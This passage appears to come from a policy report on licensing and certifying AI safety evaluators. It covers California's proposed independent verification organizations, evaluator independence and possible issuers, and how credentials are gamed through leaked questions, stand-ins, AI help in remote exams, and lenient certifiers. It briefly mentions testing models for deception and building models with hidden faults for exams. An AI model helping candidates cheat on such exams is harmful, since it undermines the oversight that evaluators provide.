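The order also called for recommendations from the agency by 16 November 2026, including on whether large developers should have IVOs working on site and whether IVOs should verify the safety documents that developers file with the state. The agency consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

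The resulting report proposes a much stricter system. None of it is law, and the legislature would have to pass new bills first.

| Question | Law signed in September 2026 | November recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Must a large developer have outside testing? | No | Yes, throughout training, development and deployment |
| What status do IVOs have? | Voluntary designation | A state licence |
| How can they lose it? | Suspension or termination, under procedures the agency has yet to write | Revocation if they lack independence or technical expertise |
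| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer | The state should consider assigning one |
| Who gets the findings? | Under AB 1405, the company that had the audit | State regulators, without redactions |

The licences would go to organisations. An engineer working for a licensed IVO wouldn't need her own, so the November report doesn't propose the individual licences Sharma wants for AI engineers. The state could still ask how many of an IVO's staff had passed a recognised exam.

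IVOs would also turn the state's standards into test procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. That would give them a lot of discretion. One IVO might read a standard on deception as requiring 200 trials and another as requiring 3,000, and a developer free to choose would have reason to pick the first. The state would need to compare their procedures, perhaps by having several IVOs test the same model with a known fault.

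Wiblin says the field doesn't yet have enough qualified independent evaluators to audit every leading developer in depth. An exam could help IVOs find capable people from other fields, such as hospital software.

Timing is another problem. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Wiblin expects an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency law could take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed independent verification but hasn't said what a licence should require.

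Other states may face the same choices. Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit duty, which California's two new laws lack. The effect of an audit duty depends heavily on who may perform the audit. If a law requires only an independent third party, the developer decides who is good enough. Requiring a registered auditor limits that choice only as much as the register's entry rules do.

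### Britain's plan to start with individuals

In its 2025 AI assurance roadmap, the UK government considered certifying or registering assurance professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It decided to start with the professionals. A certifier needs a settled standard before it can approve a process or a firm, and AI assurance has few settled standards. A professional scheme can begin with a code of ethics and a description of the skills people need, then add an exam once practitioners agree on what to test.

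The government had found it hard to judge the quality of existing certifications. UKAS has since accredited PECB schemes, but these wouldn't help the programmer show that she can test a model for deception.

The UK Cyber Security Council offers a model for a new profession. It holds a royal charter and sets standards for people who work in cyber security. It licenses existing professional bodies to assess candidates against those standards in particular specialisms, and it keeps a register of people who hold its titles.

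A similar council for AI assurance could have one specialism for testing models and another for auditing a company's policies. The programmer and the insurance company's lawyer would then take different exams under the same code of conduct. Several professional bodies could offer each exam, which might keep fees down, but the council would have to watch for leniency. If one body passed 80% of its candidates and another passed 50% of an equally good group, most candidates would soon choose the first. The council could re-mark a sample of papers from each body to prevent this.

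AI assurance starts from a weaker position than cyber security did, because there are fewer experienced people to write and mark the exams. The BCS-chaired consortium launched in June 2026 and was still drafting its competency framework in September.

### Evaluators who need developers' goodwill

A developer can influence an evaluation without asking anyone to change a result. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, relies on developers' cooperation. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" because they want the companies to keep working with them, CalMatters reports. This concern will matter to more governments if audits spread. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and what the pitfalls are, according to Johnson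 (2026), *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

Suppose the programmer's firm earns $500,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for four years, for a total of $2 million. She has found a serious fault. If she describes it bluntly, the chance that the developer drops her firm straight away rises from 5% to 25%. That increase of 20 percentage points costs the firm an expected $400,000. She might write the blunt report anyway, but she would have a strong reason to call the fault "moderate".

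SB 813 only partly addresses this problem. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. A developer could follow that rule by paying in full for a critical report, then hire a different IVO the next year. The agency must consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgement, but it would struggle to prove why a developer had switched.

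With pooled funding, developers would pay into one fund, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use, and a board they didn't control would pay the evaluators. A developer couldn't punish the programmer by withholding her fee, but it could still answer her questions slowly or give her a restricted version of the model, so she would also need a legal right of access. According to Wiblin, the November recommendations would give licensed evaluators full access to the people and information they need.

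The November report also suggests a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud computing initiative, rather than to a pooled fund for evaluators. The surcharge might help academic evaluators who can't afford enough computing power, but it wouldn't weaken the link between an evaluator and its customer.

Having the state assign evaluators would weaken that link more directly. If officials chose the evaluator, a developer couldn't look for a lenient one, and the programmer wouldn't lose next year's contract by being blunt, though she might worry about pleasing the officials. The officials would also need to know who could test what, since an expert on deception may be a poor choice for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A register of people who had passed exams in each specialism would be very useful to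 them.

Auditors can also depend on the companies they audit for future jobs. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after finishing its audit. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. The programmer could therefore apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. But a longer ban might discourage good engineers from joining evaluation firms if it cut them off from the main employers in the field.

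AB 1405 is stricter about people who move from a developer to an auditing firm. The firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, she worked for the company being audited and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The same small group of people also writes much of the policy. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and that another has joined the California emergency services office. The state consulted that office on its November report, which Cuéllar then welcomed on Anthropic's behalf. Nothing suggests that this was improper, and moving between jobs spreads knowledge. But an issuer that required examiners to have no ties to developers or regulators would have very few candidates.

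### Possible issuers compared

An issuer needs people who can judge a test, some distance from those who profit from the result, and a name that employers recognise. No existing type of organisation has all three:

| Issuer | Expertise in testing models | Independence from developers | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional body | Would have to bring it in | Fairly good | Good, especially among ordinary employers |
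| University | Strong in a few departments | Mixed, because many need companies' computing power | Employers understand degrees, but few people can take one |
| Evaluators' association | Strong | Weak if its members depend on developers' business | Small, unless a law or large customer relies on it |
| Government | Depends on pay and budget | Good, but politicians may interfere | Wide within its own country |
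| AI developers | Strongest | None when the subject is their own models | Wide, thanks to famous names |

Professional bodies such as ISACA and ISC2 already know how to write questions, run exams and handle appeals. To mark a practical exam, they would have to hire evaluators, whose time is scarce, for the seven hours per candidate estimated earlier. A large association would also be tempted to broaden the syllabus, because thousands of auditors might pay for a general exam in AI safety, while only a few hundred people might take one in detecting deception. But the insurance company would learn much less about an engineer from the general exam.

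A university could assess a student over a year of work instead of in a single exam. But Hatheway (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that universities have lost much of their capacity to companies. Hatheway says that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most researchers able to evaluate the leading systems work for the companies building them. Those who stay at universities rely on corporate partnerships for computing power, which affects the questions they ask. A university that tested candidates on smaller, openly available models would depend less on companies, though its graduates would have less practice with the models that worry regulators most.

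An evaluators' association would know best what a bad evaluation looks like. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors already brings together people from industry, universities and civil society. Shea Brown, one of its founding members, also runs BABL AI, the auditing company that offers the red teaming bootcamp, and testified in favour of AB 1405, according to BABL AI. Brown has useful experience, but audit firms gain from rules that increase demand for their services. An association of such firms could make its exam too hard, to keep out competitors, or too easy, so that members could sell more courses. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 would help, since the draft standard doesn't let a single interest group dominate scheme design.

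A government could give a credential more reach than anyone else by writing it into a law or contract, but American experience shows why it may be a poor examiner. The federal centre that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference and others think the change could bring more money and attention, but in either case candidates would want an exam that continues under a new president.

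These problems are easier to manage if several organisations share the work. A professional body could run the exam and keep the register, while evaluators from rival organisations wrote and marked the tasks. A state agency could accept the result as evidence without controlling who passes. The professional body would need enough independent funding to be able to fail a candidate whose employer supplies its examiners.

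Developers shouldn't decide who is qualified to test their models, but an exam would be much better with their help. They could lend computing power and train models with hidden faults for candidates to find. The examiners would then have to alter the faults themselves, because otherwise a developer's staff could know the answers before the exam.

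## How could a safety credential be gamed?

Candidates could cheat on a safety exam by buying leaked questions, sending a stand-in or getting answers from an AI model. Supervised exams with fresh practical tasks would prevent much of this, at some cost. They wouldn't stop a certifier from lowering its pass mark to sell more certificates, or an employer from using its certified staff as advertising.

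### What cheating does to a pass

Suppose 100 people take the exam for model testers and 20 of them are competent. If 80% of the competent candidates and 10% of the others pass, the certifier issues 24 certificates, and 16 of the holders (67%) are competent. If someone then leaks the tasks and half of the candidates who aren't competent pass, there are 56 holders, and only 29% are competent. An employer who picked from all 100 candidates at random would have a 20% chance of getting a competent one, so the certificate would lose most of its value.

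In general, if a share p of candidates is competent, a is their chance of passing and b is everyone else's, the share of holders who are competent is:

share = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

When few candidates are competent, even a small rise in b greatly increases the share of certificates that go to people who can't do the job. In this example, raising b from 10% to 20% brings that share to half.

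The certifier should notice a big leak, because the pass rate would jump from 24% to 56%. If b rose only to 20%, the pass rate would be 32%, and the certifier could easily attribute the increase to better preparation.

### Leaked questions and stand-ins

Websites known as brain dumps sell stolen exam questions for candidates to memorise. Caveon, which sells exam security, estimates that more than 1,500 of these sites cover IT certifications, compared with about 500 preparation sites that seem legitimate. CompTIA, a large IT certifier, has put cheating on IT certification exams at less than 5%, according to a CIO magazine article from about 2014. Caveon benefits if cheating looks common and CompTIA benefits if it looks rare, so neither estimate is very reliable. But even 5% could matter, because if five of the 100 candidates cheated and would otherwise have failed, the share of competent holders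 would fall from 67% to 55%.

A safety exam would probably have too few candidates to attract many commercial sites that sell leaked questions. But the candidates would be more likely to know each other, and one message could spoil a task that took weeks to build. For example, a candidate who has heard that the test model exaggerates warranties when its instructions mention sales targets can find the fault in minutes.

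Certifiers often can't shut down the sellers of brain dumps (leaked exam questions) or the networks that supply stand-in test takers. In an interview published by FE News, Pete Van Dyke said that many of these operate outside the United States, so suing them would be slow and expensive for his American company. He also described Facebook groups where several people a day offer to take exams for others.

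In October 2024 prosecutors in Houston charged five people over an alleged stand-in ring for Texas's teacher certification tests. About 430 tests were fraudulent and more than 210 unqualified teachers were certified, according to court documents reported by Click2Houston (2024). Candidates typically paid about $2,500, according to The Texas Tribune's *Hundreds illegally got Texas teacher licenses through cheating ring* (2024). The alleged organiser, a school basketball coach, shared roughly 20% of the money with a proctor at a test site, Texas Standard reported. If these allegations are right, getting past the supervision at an official test centre cost about $500 per candidate.

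Prosecutors traced the false teacher certifications to May 2020. They learned of the scheme from a former coach who confessed while applying to become a police officer, according to KERA News' *At least 200 Texas teachers have been falsely certified in cheating ring* (2024).

To catch stand-ins, the test-centre company Pearson VUE (2021) scans the veins in candidates' palms and keeps a single record for each person. This should catch a stand-in who comes back under a second name. It would be less useful on the first visit, when the centre has no earlier scan and must rely on identity documents. A stand-in who takes one exam for one friend could therefore get through with a good fake document. A certification with 200 candidates a year would attract more favours of this kind than organised cheating rings.

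### AI help in remote exams

Language models can pass multiple-choice exams in AI governance. Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025), in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, gave ten models 99 questions from an official sample exam for the AIGP. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 93.9% right and the weakest, a small open model from Meta, got 72.7%. Nine of the ten scored above 83.3%, which Witherspoon and colleagues treated as a certain pass.

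The models took a sample exam, not the real one, and IAPP doesn't publish a fixed passing percentage. Some of the questions may also have appeared in the models' training data. But the models had no notes or internet access, and they are all now more than a year old. Someone taking the AIGP at home would probably pass if they could get the questions to a model without the remote supervisor noticing. There don't seem to be any published cases of this, though certifiers have little reason to publicise them.

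The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) introduced remote exams during the Covid-19 pandemic but later decided that the risk of cheating was too high. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that online safeguards could no longer keep up with cheating methods, particularly those using AI, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*. Since March 2026, ACCA has held its scheduled exams in centres, except in countries that don't have one. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* lists one other exception, a diploma in sustainability that candidates can still take remotely in any country.

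ACCA's change could give a rough idea of how common remote cheating was. Some students planned to watch whether pass rates fell in March 2026, according to PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*. A large fall would suggest that cheating had been common, but it could have other causes, such as tiring journeys to the centre. Most ACCA students already took their exams in centres, so even widespread cheating at home might barely change the overall pass rate.

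Practical tests that people take at home are also vulnerable. Anthropic has used one since early 2024 to hire performance engineers, who make AI code run faster. Candidates speed up a program for a simulated AI chip. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* reports that more than 1,000 people have completed the test and dozens of them now work at the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* explains that Anthropic has had to revise the test three times because its own models did so well. Earlier versions of Claude beat more than half of the applicants, and Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best of them within the two-hour limit.

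The latest version of Anthropic's hiring test has unusual constraints inspired by programming puzzles. Strange tasks may be harder for a model trained mostly on ordinary code, but they are less like the job, so the test might predict job performance less well. Letting candidates use AI would avoid this trade-off, but the certifier would need to give everyone the same model so that candidates couldn't get better results by paying for a better one.

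### Cheating inside professional firms

In July 2025, a partner at KPMG Australia took an internal course on using AI. The partner uploaded the course's reference manual to an AI tool to answer a test question, which broke company policy. KPMG fined the partner A$10,000 and ordered a retake, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026). *KPMG partner fined A$10,000 for using AI tools to cheat* (Goreja, 2026) reports that the firm caught 28 people using AI to cheat on internal tests that financial year.

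An employee who uses AI to search a manual may be doing the job well, so a certifier that bans AI needs to decide which skills candidates must show without it. For model testers, it could reasonably ban AI when candidates explain what a result means but allow it when they write code.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022), 49 American audit staff at the accountancy firm EY sent or received answer keys between 2017 and 2021 for the ethics exams that accountants must pass to get a licence. Hundreds more cheated on the courses that accountants take to keep their licences, including courses on ethics. Between 2012 and 2015, more than 200 had used a software flaw that let people pass after answering as little as one question correctly.

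EY disciplined staff over the software flaw and added prominent warnings to its tests, but it added no new controls to detect cheating. In June 2019 the head of its American business reminded everyone not to share answers, after the SEC had fined a rival for similar behaviour. Another 91 people requested, used or shared answer keys after that message.

The SEC also found that EY had misled its investigators. When they asked about complaints of cheating, EY's reply suggested that it had no current problem, although an employee had reported a shared answer key the day before. The SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022) reports that EY admitted the facts and agreed to pay $100 million. The California Board of Accountancy (2023) then put the firm on probation for two years and added a $1.8 million penalty.

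More than 500 professionals at KPMG Netherlands cheated on compulsory training tests between 2017 and 2022, according to Ho (2024), in *US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands for Exam Cheating*. Senior leaders were among those who shared answers. The firm falsely told the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, that it had not known about the cheating until a whistleblower came forward in July 2022, even though members of its own boards had already taken part. The regulator fined the firm $25 million and permanently banned its former head of assurance from working for the audit firms it regulates (PCAOB, 2024).

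In June 2025 the regulator fined the Dutch arms of Deloitte, PwC and EY a total of $8.5 million for similar cheating, which involved hundreds of people at each firm (PCAOB, 2025). According to CFO Dive, the fines would have been much larger if the firms had cooperated less. KPMG Australia paid $450,000 over misconduct in its internal tests more than four years before the AI course case became public (KPMG Australia, 2021).

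Accountants have licences, codes of conduct and powerful regulators, and many have still cheated on tests. Some at EY blamed their workload, and others cheated after failing a test several times. Colleagues who knew but didn't report it often said they didn't realise that sharing answers was cheating, or didn't want to get anyone into trouble. Safety researchers are probably susceptible to the same pressures and excuses.

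Most of the known cases involved training tests that staff took at work, so certifiers can learn more from them about renewal than about a supervised entrance exam. If a certified tester has to pass a short online test every two years, she may ask a colleague what was on it. A certifier would also find such cheating harder to uncover than the accountancy regulators did, because it couldn't fine AI developers or compel them to hand over emails.

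### Issuers that lower the standard

A certifier that also sells training wants its students to pass, since few people would buy a course if most of its students failed the exam. Without leaking any questions, it can teach the kinds of problem it knows will come up and drop exam tasks that its course covers badly. Weak candidates then pass more easily, as they did after the coaching in Spence's model, while the syllabus and pass mark look unchanged.

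Renewal fees create a similar incentive. IAPP charges non-members $250 for each two-year term. At that rate, the 24 holders in the first example would pay $6,000 and the 56 holders after the leak would pay $14,000. A certifier that lowered its pass mark enough to certify 56 people instead of 24 would collect the extra $8,000 at the next renewal, while employers might take years to notice that holders had become less competent. Certifiers don't always gain from being lenient, because people who fail often pay to try again, and an association with an established name has more to lose than a start-up selling its first exam.

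Certifiers can also sell more certificates by choosing a broad title. "Certified AI Safety Professional" would appeal to far more people, including lawyers, auditors and security staff, than "Certified in Testing Language Models for Deception", even if both titles required the same exam. An insurer would probably read the broader title as evidence that the holder can judge whether any AI system is safe. The Cloud Security Alliance's "Trusted AI Safety Expert" is a real title with this ambiguity.

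Even researchers can mistake a test of knowledge about a job for a test of the ability to do it. In *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset*, Noever and Ciolino (2023) tested two early language models on 1,149 professional certifications, and GPT-3 passed 39% of them. They also reported that a newer model scored 100% on the OSCP. But the real OSCP is a day-long practical hacking exam, so the model had presumably answered written practice questions. A person might do equally well on those questions without ever having broken into a computer system.

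An honest certificate for model testers would state the tasks the holder completed, the version of the exam and the expiry date. It would look less impressive on a CV, so a certifier competing for candidates might not offer it voluntarily.

### Employers that use certificates for show

An evaluation firm that wanted California to designate it as an independent verification organization (IVO) could hire certified testers mainly for show. Suppose the firm has two certified testers and ten untrained juniors, and the certified testers each work 1,600 hours a year and sign 200 reports between them. They would have at most 16 hours for each report. That may be enough to read a report and check some of its logs, but rarely enough to rerun a doubtful test.

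An official who only counted certificates might prefer a firm with more certified staff, even if they did little of the testing, to one where a single certified tester runs every test. The official would do better to ask each firm who designed the tests, who ran them and how many hours each person spent. Firms would object to the paperwork, and a dishonest one could invent the hours, but the state could then punish it for making a false statement.

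Developers can also use staff credentials to sell a product. Suppose the insurance company is shopping for a customer service model, and one supplier advertises that "certified AI safety professionals" tested its model. The claim could be true even if the testers found a serious fault, had only two days or tested an earlier version. The lawyer should ask for the testers' report and check that it covers the version on sale.

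A certifier could forbid anyone to use its name as evidence that a product is safe. The ban would be awkward to enforce, because the certifier's agreement is with the tester it certified, not with the developer that employs her. The certifier could take legal action against the developer for misusing its name, but that would be expensive. It shouldn't withdraw the tester's certificate over an advertisement she never saw.

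Customers can also create bad incentives by requiring a credential. When an insurance company only accepts evaluations from certified staff, an evaluation firm could lose its contract if its tester fails her renewal. If she passes on a second attempt, her manager has a reason not to ask how she did it.

### Portfolios and references

Employers who ignored exams and judged candidates by their papers could still be gamed. A researcher can test 20 ideas, none of them correct, and publish the one that looks significant by chance. With the usual 5% significance threshold and independent tests, the probability of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An employer who saw only that paper might think she had made a discovery.

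Colleagues can add each other's names to papers. A code repository used to be reasonable evidence that its owner could program, but a model may now have written all of it. Neither is necessarily fraud, since AI tools are a normal part of the job and people disagree about how much help deserves authorship. An interviewer can find out more by asking the applicant to change one of their experiments and predict the result.

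References are vulnerable because the referee may have something to gain. A mentor wants her former fellows to find jobs, partly because funders judge training programmes by how many do. Two researchers can recommend each other. A small field offers some protection, since a referee who praises a weak applicant will meet the disappointed employer again. The insurance company has much less of this protection because its recruiters don't know the referee and may never hire another tester.

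There is little evidence about how often people game credentials in AI safety. Referees can still answer dishonestly when asked standard questions like the ones MATS uses.

### When a credential becomes prestigious

Some people in alignment research worry that money and outside prestige attract newcomers who want the rewards but don't understand the problem. These newcomers have an incentive to change what counts as good work. They could earn respect for AI safety by solving hard alignment problems, but they might find it easier to apply the term "AI safety" to work that people already respect, such as making self-driving cars more reliable.

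A credential could become a weaker sign of competence even if nobody cheated. Suppose an exam for model testers passes 80% of competent candidates and 10% of the others. If 20 of its 100 candidates are competent, 16 of them pass along with 8 others, so 67% of holders are competent. Then the exam becomes famous and attracts 200 more candidates, of whom only 10 are competent. At the same pass rates, 24 competent candidates and 27 others pass, and the share of competent holders falls to 47%.

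But the number of competent holders rises from 16 to 24. Employers would need to rely less on the certificate alone, but might decide that having eight more competent people in the field was worth it. The certifier could also raise the pass mark as more weak candidates applied.

Critics of this worry point out that mixed motives haven't ruined other fields. People often do useful work for money and status, and some researchers first worked on alignment because they wanted attention on a forum. AI research became very prestigious without slowing down, although it attracted plenty of hype. One critic also thought alignment research was unusually easy to check in detail, which may be true of a mathematical argument but is much less true of a test that found no deception.

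The bigger danger is probably that newcomers take over the exam. If most credential holders worked in general AI risk management, they could vote to replace the practical task with questions about company policy, and future holders would need less technical skill. A certifier could prevent this by reserving most seats on its exam board for people who currently test models.

### Countermeasures and their costs

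A certifier would have to combine several defences, since each one leaves some kinds of gaming untouched:

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks | Memorised questions and answers | Experts' time to build tasks of equal difficulty |
| Supervised centres | Hidden AI help and most stand-ins | Travel and centre fees |
| Oral checks | Passing off someone else's work | Two examiners' time for each candidate |
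| Published pass rates | Quietly lowering the standard | Little money, but some risk of misleading people |
| Audits of issuers | Hidden conflicts between training and examining | Fees that candidates end up paying |
| Withdrawal | Keeping a certificate after proven cheating | Investigations and appeals |

New exam tasks are expensive for a small certification program. If it cost $10,000 to train a model with a hidden fault and try it out on experienced testers, using that model for 50 candidates would add $200 to the cost of each exam, while retiring it after ten would add $1,000. These figures are guesses, but they show why a certifier would be tempted to reuse a task for too long.

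Certifiers can also use new questions, such as the AIGP's 15 unscored ones, to detect leaks. A candidate who gets 95% of the old questions right but only 50% of the new ones may have memorised the old ones. The gap could also be luck, because on 15 questions the score of someone who knows 70% of the material would typically vary by about 12 percentage points. The comparison is more reliable for a whole test centre, where a large gap across 100 candidates would be hard to explain without a leak.

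Supervised centres shift some of the cost to candidates. PQ Magazine reported that after ACCA's announcement, students complained that Northern Ireland had only one centre and Devon and Cornwall had none. One student faced a 280-mile round trip. The hospital programmer might also need childcare and an overnight stay for an eight-hour practical. A certifier could pay travel costs for people who can't afford them. It should also send two supervisors who don't know each other, because the Houston ring allegedly needed to pay only one.

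An oral check would undo much of the damage from leaked tasks. Suppose the 56 people who passed with the leaked tasks each face two examiners, who fail 30 of the 40 weak candidates and wrongly fail one of the 16 competent ones. Of the 25 who remain, 15 (60%) are competent. Each check takes two hours of expert time at $150 an hour, so it costs $300 per person, or $16,800 for all 56. Checking a random quarter of them would cost $4,200. This would catch far fewer cheats, but the risk of being picked might deter some people from cheating.

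Certifiers should publish separate pass rates for people who took their own course and for everyone else. If the rates were 60% and 25%, the course might be excellent, or its teachers might know too much about the exam. An outside auditor could check which is true by giving both groups a task the teachers had never seen. A single overall pass rate would be easier to misread because it also changes when stronger or weaker people apply. Certifiers might also fail a few borderline candidates to look strict.

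An auditor that checks a credential issuer has its own conflict of interest if the issuer pays it and can switch to a more lenient one. A public regulator doesn't depend on those fees, and the fines on accountancy firms show how much it can do with legal powers. But it does depend on politicians. Republican lawmakers were proposing to abolish the American audit regulator when it fined the three Dutch firms, according to CFO Dive.

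Withdrawing the credential is a common penalty for individuals who cheat. CompTIA's *What Is Proxy Testing and Why It Sets You Up for Failure* warns that people who have someone else take their exam can lose their certification and the right to take future exams. ACCA can remove students from its register for misconduct. These penalties deter people only if they expect to be caught, and EY's experience suggests that warnings achieve little without better detection.

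People who spoke up exposed many of the worst cases, including the Houston ring, EY's software flaw and the cheating at KPMG Netherlands. A safety certifier should therefore offer a confidential way to report cheating, run by someone outside the field. In a profession of a few hundred people, a cheat could often guess who had reported him, so the certifier would also need to punish retaliation. It should look for supporting evidence before acting on a report, because a false accusation could end a tester's career.

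When a certifier withdraws a certificate, it should tell everyone who relied on the holder's work. If a tester hired someone to take her exam, her reports may still be correct, but developers may have released models because of them. Someone competent would have to rerun the most important tests, starting with the models still in use.
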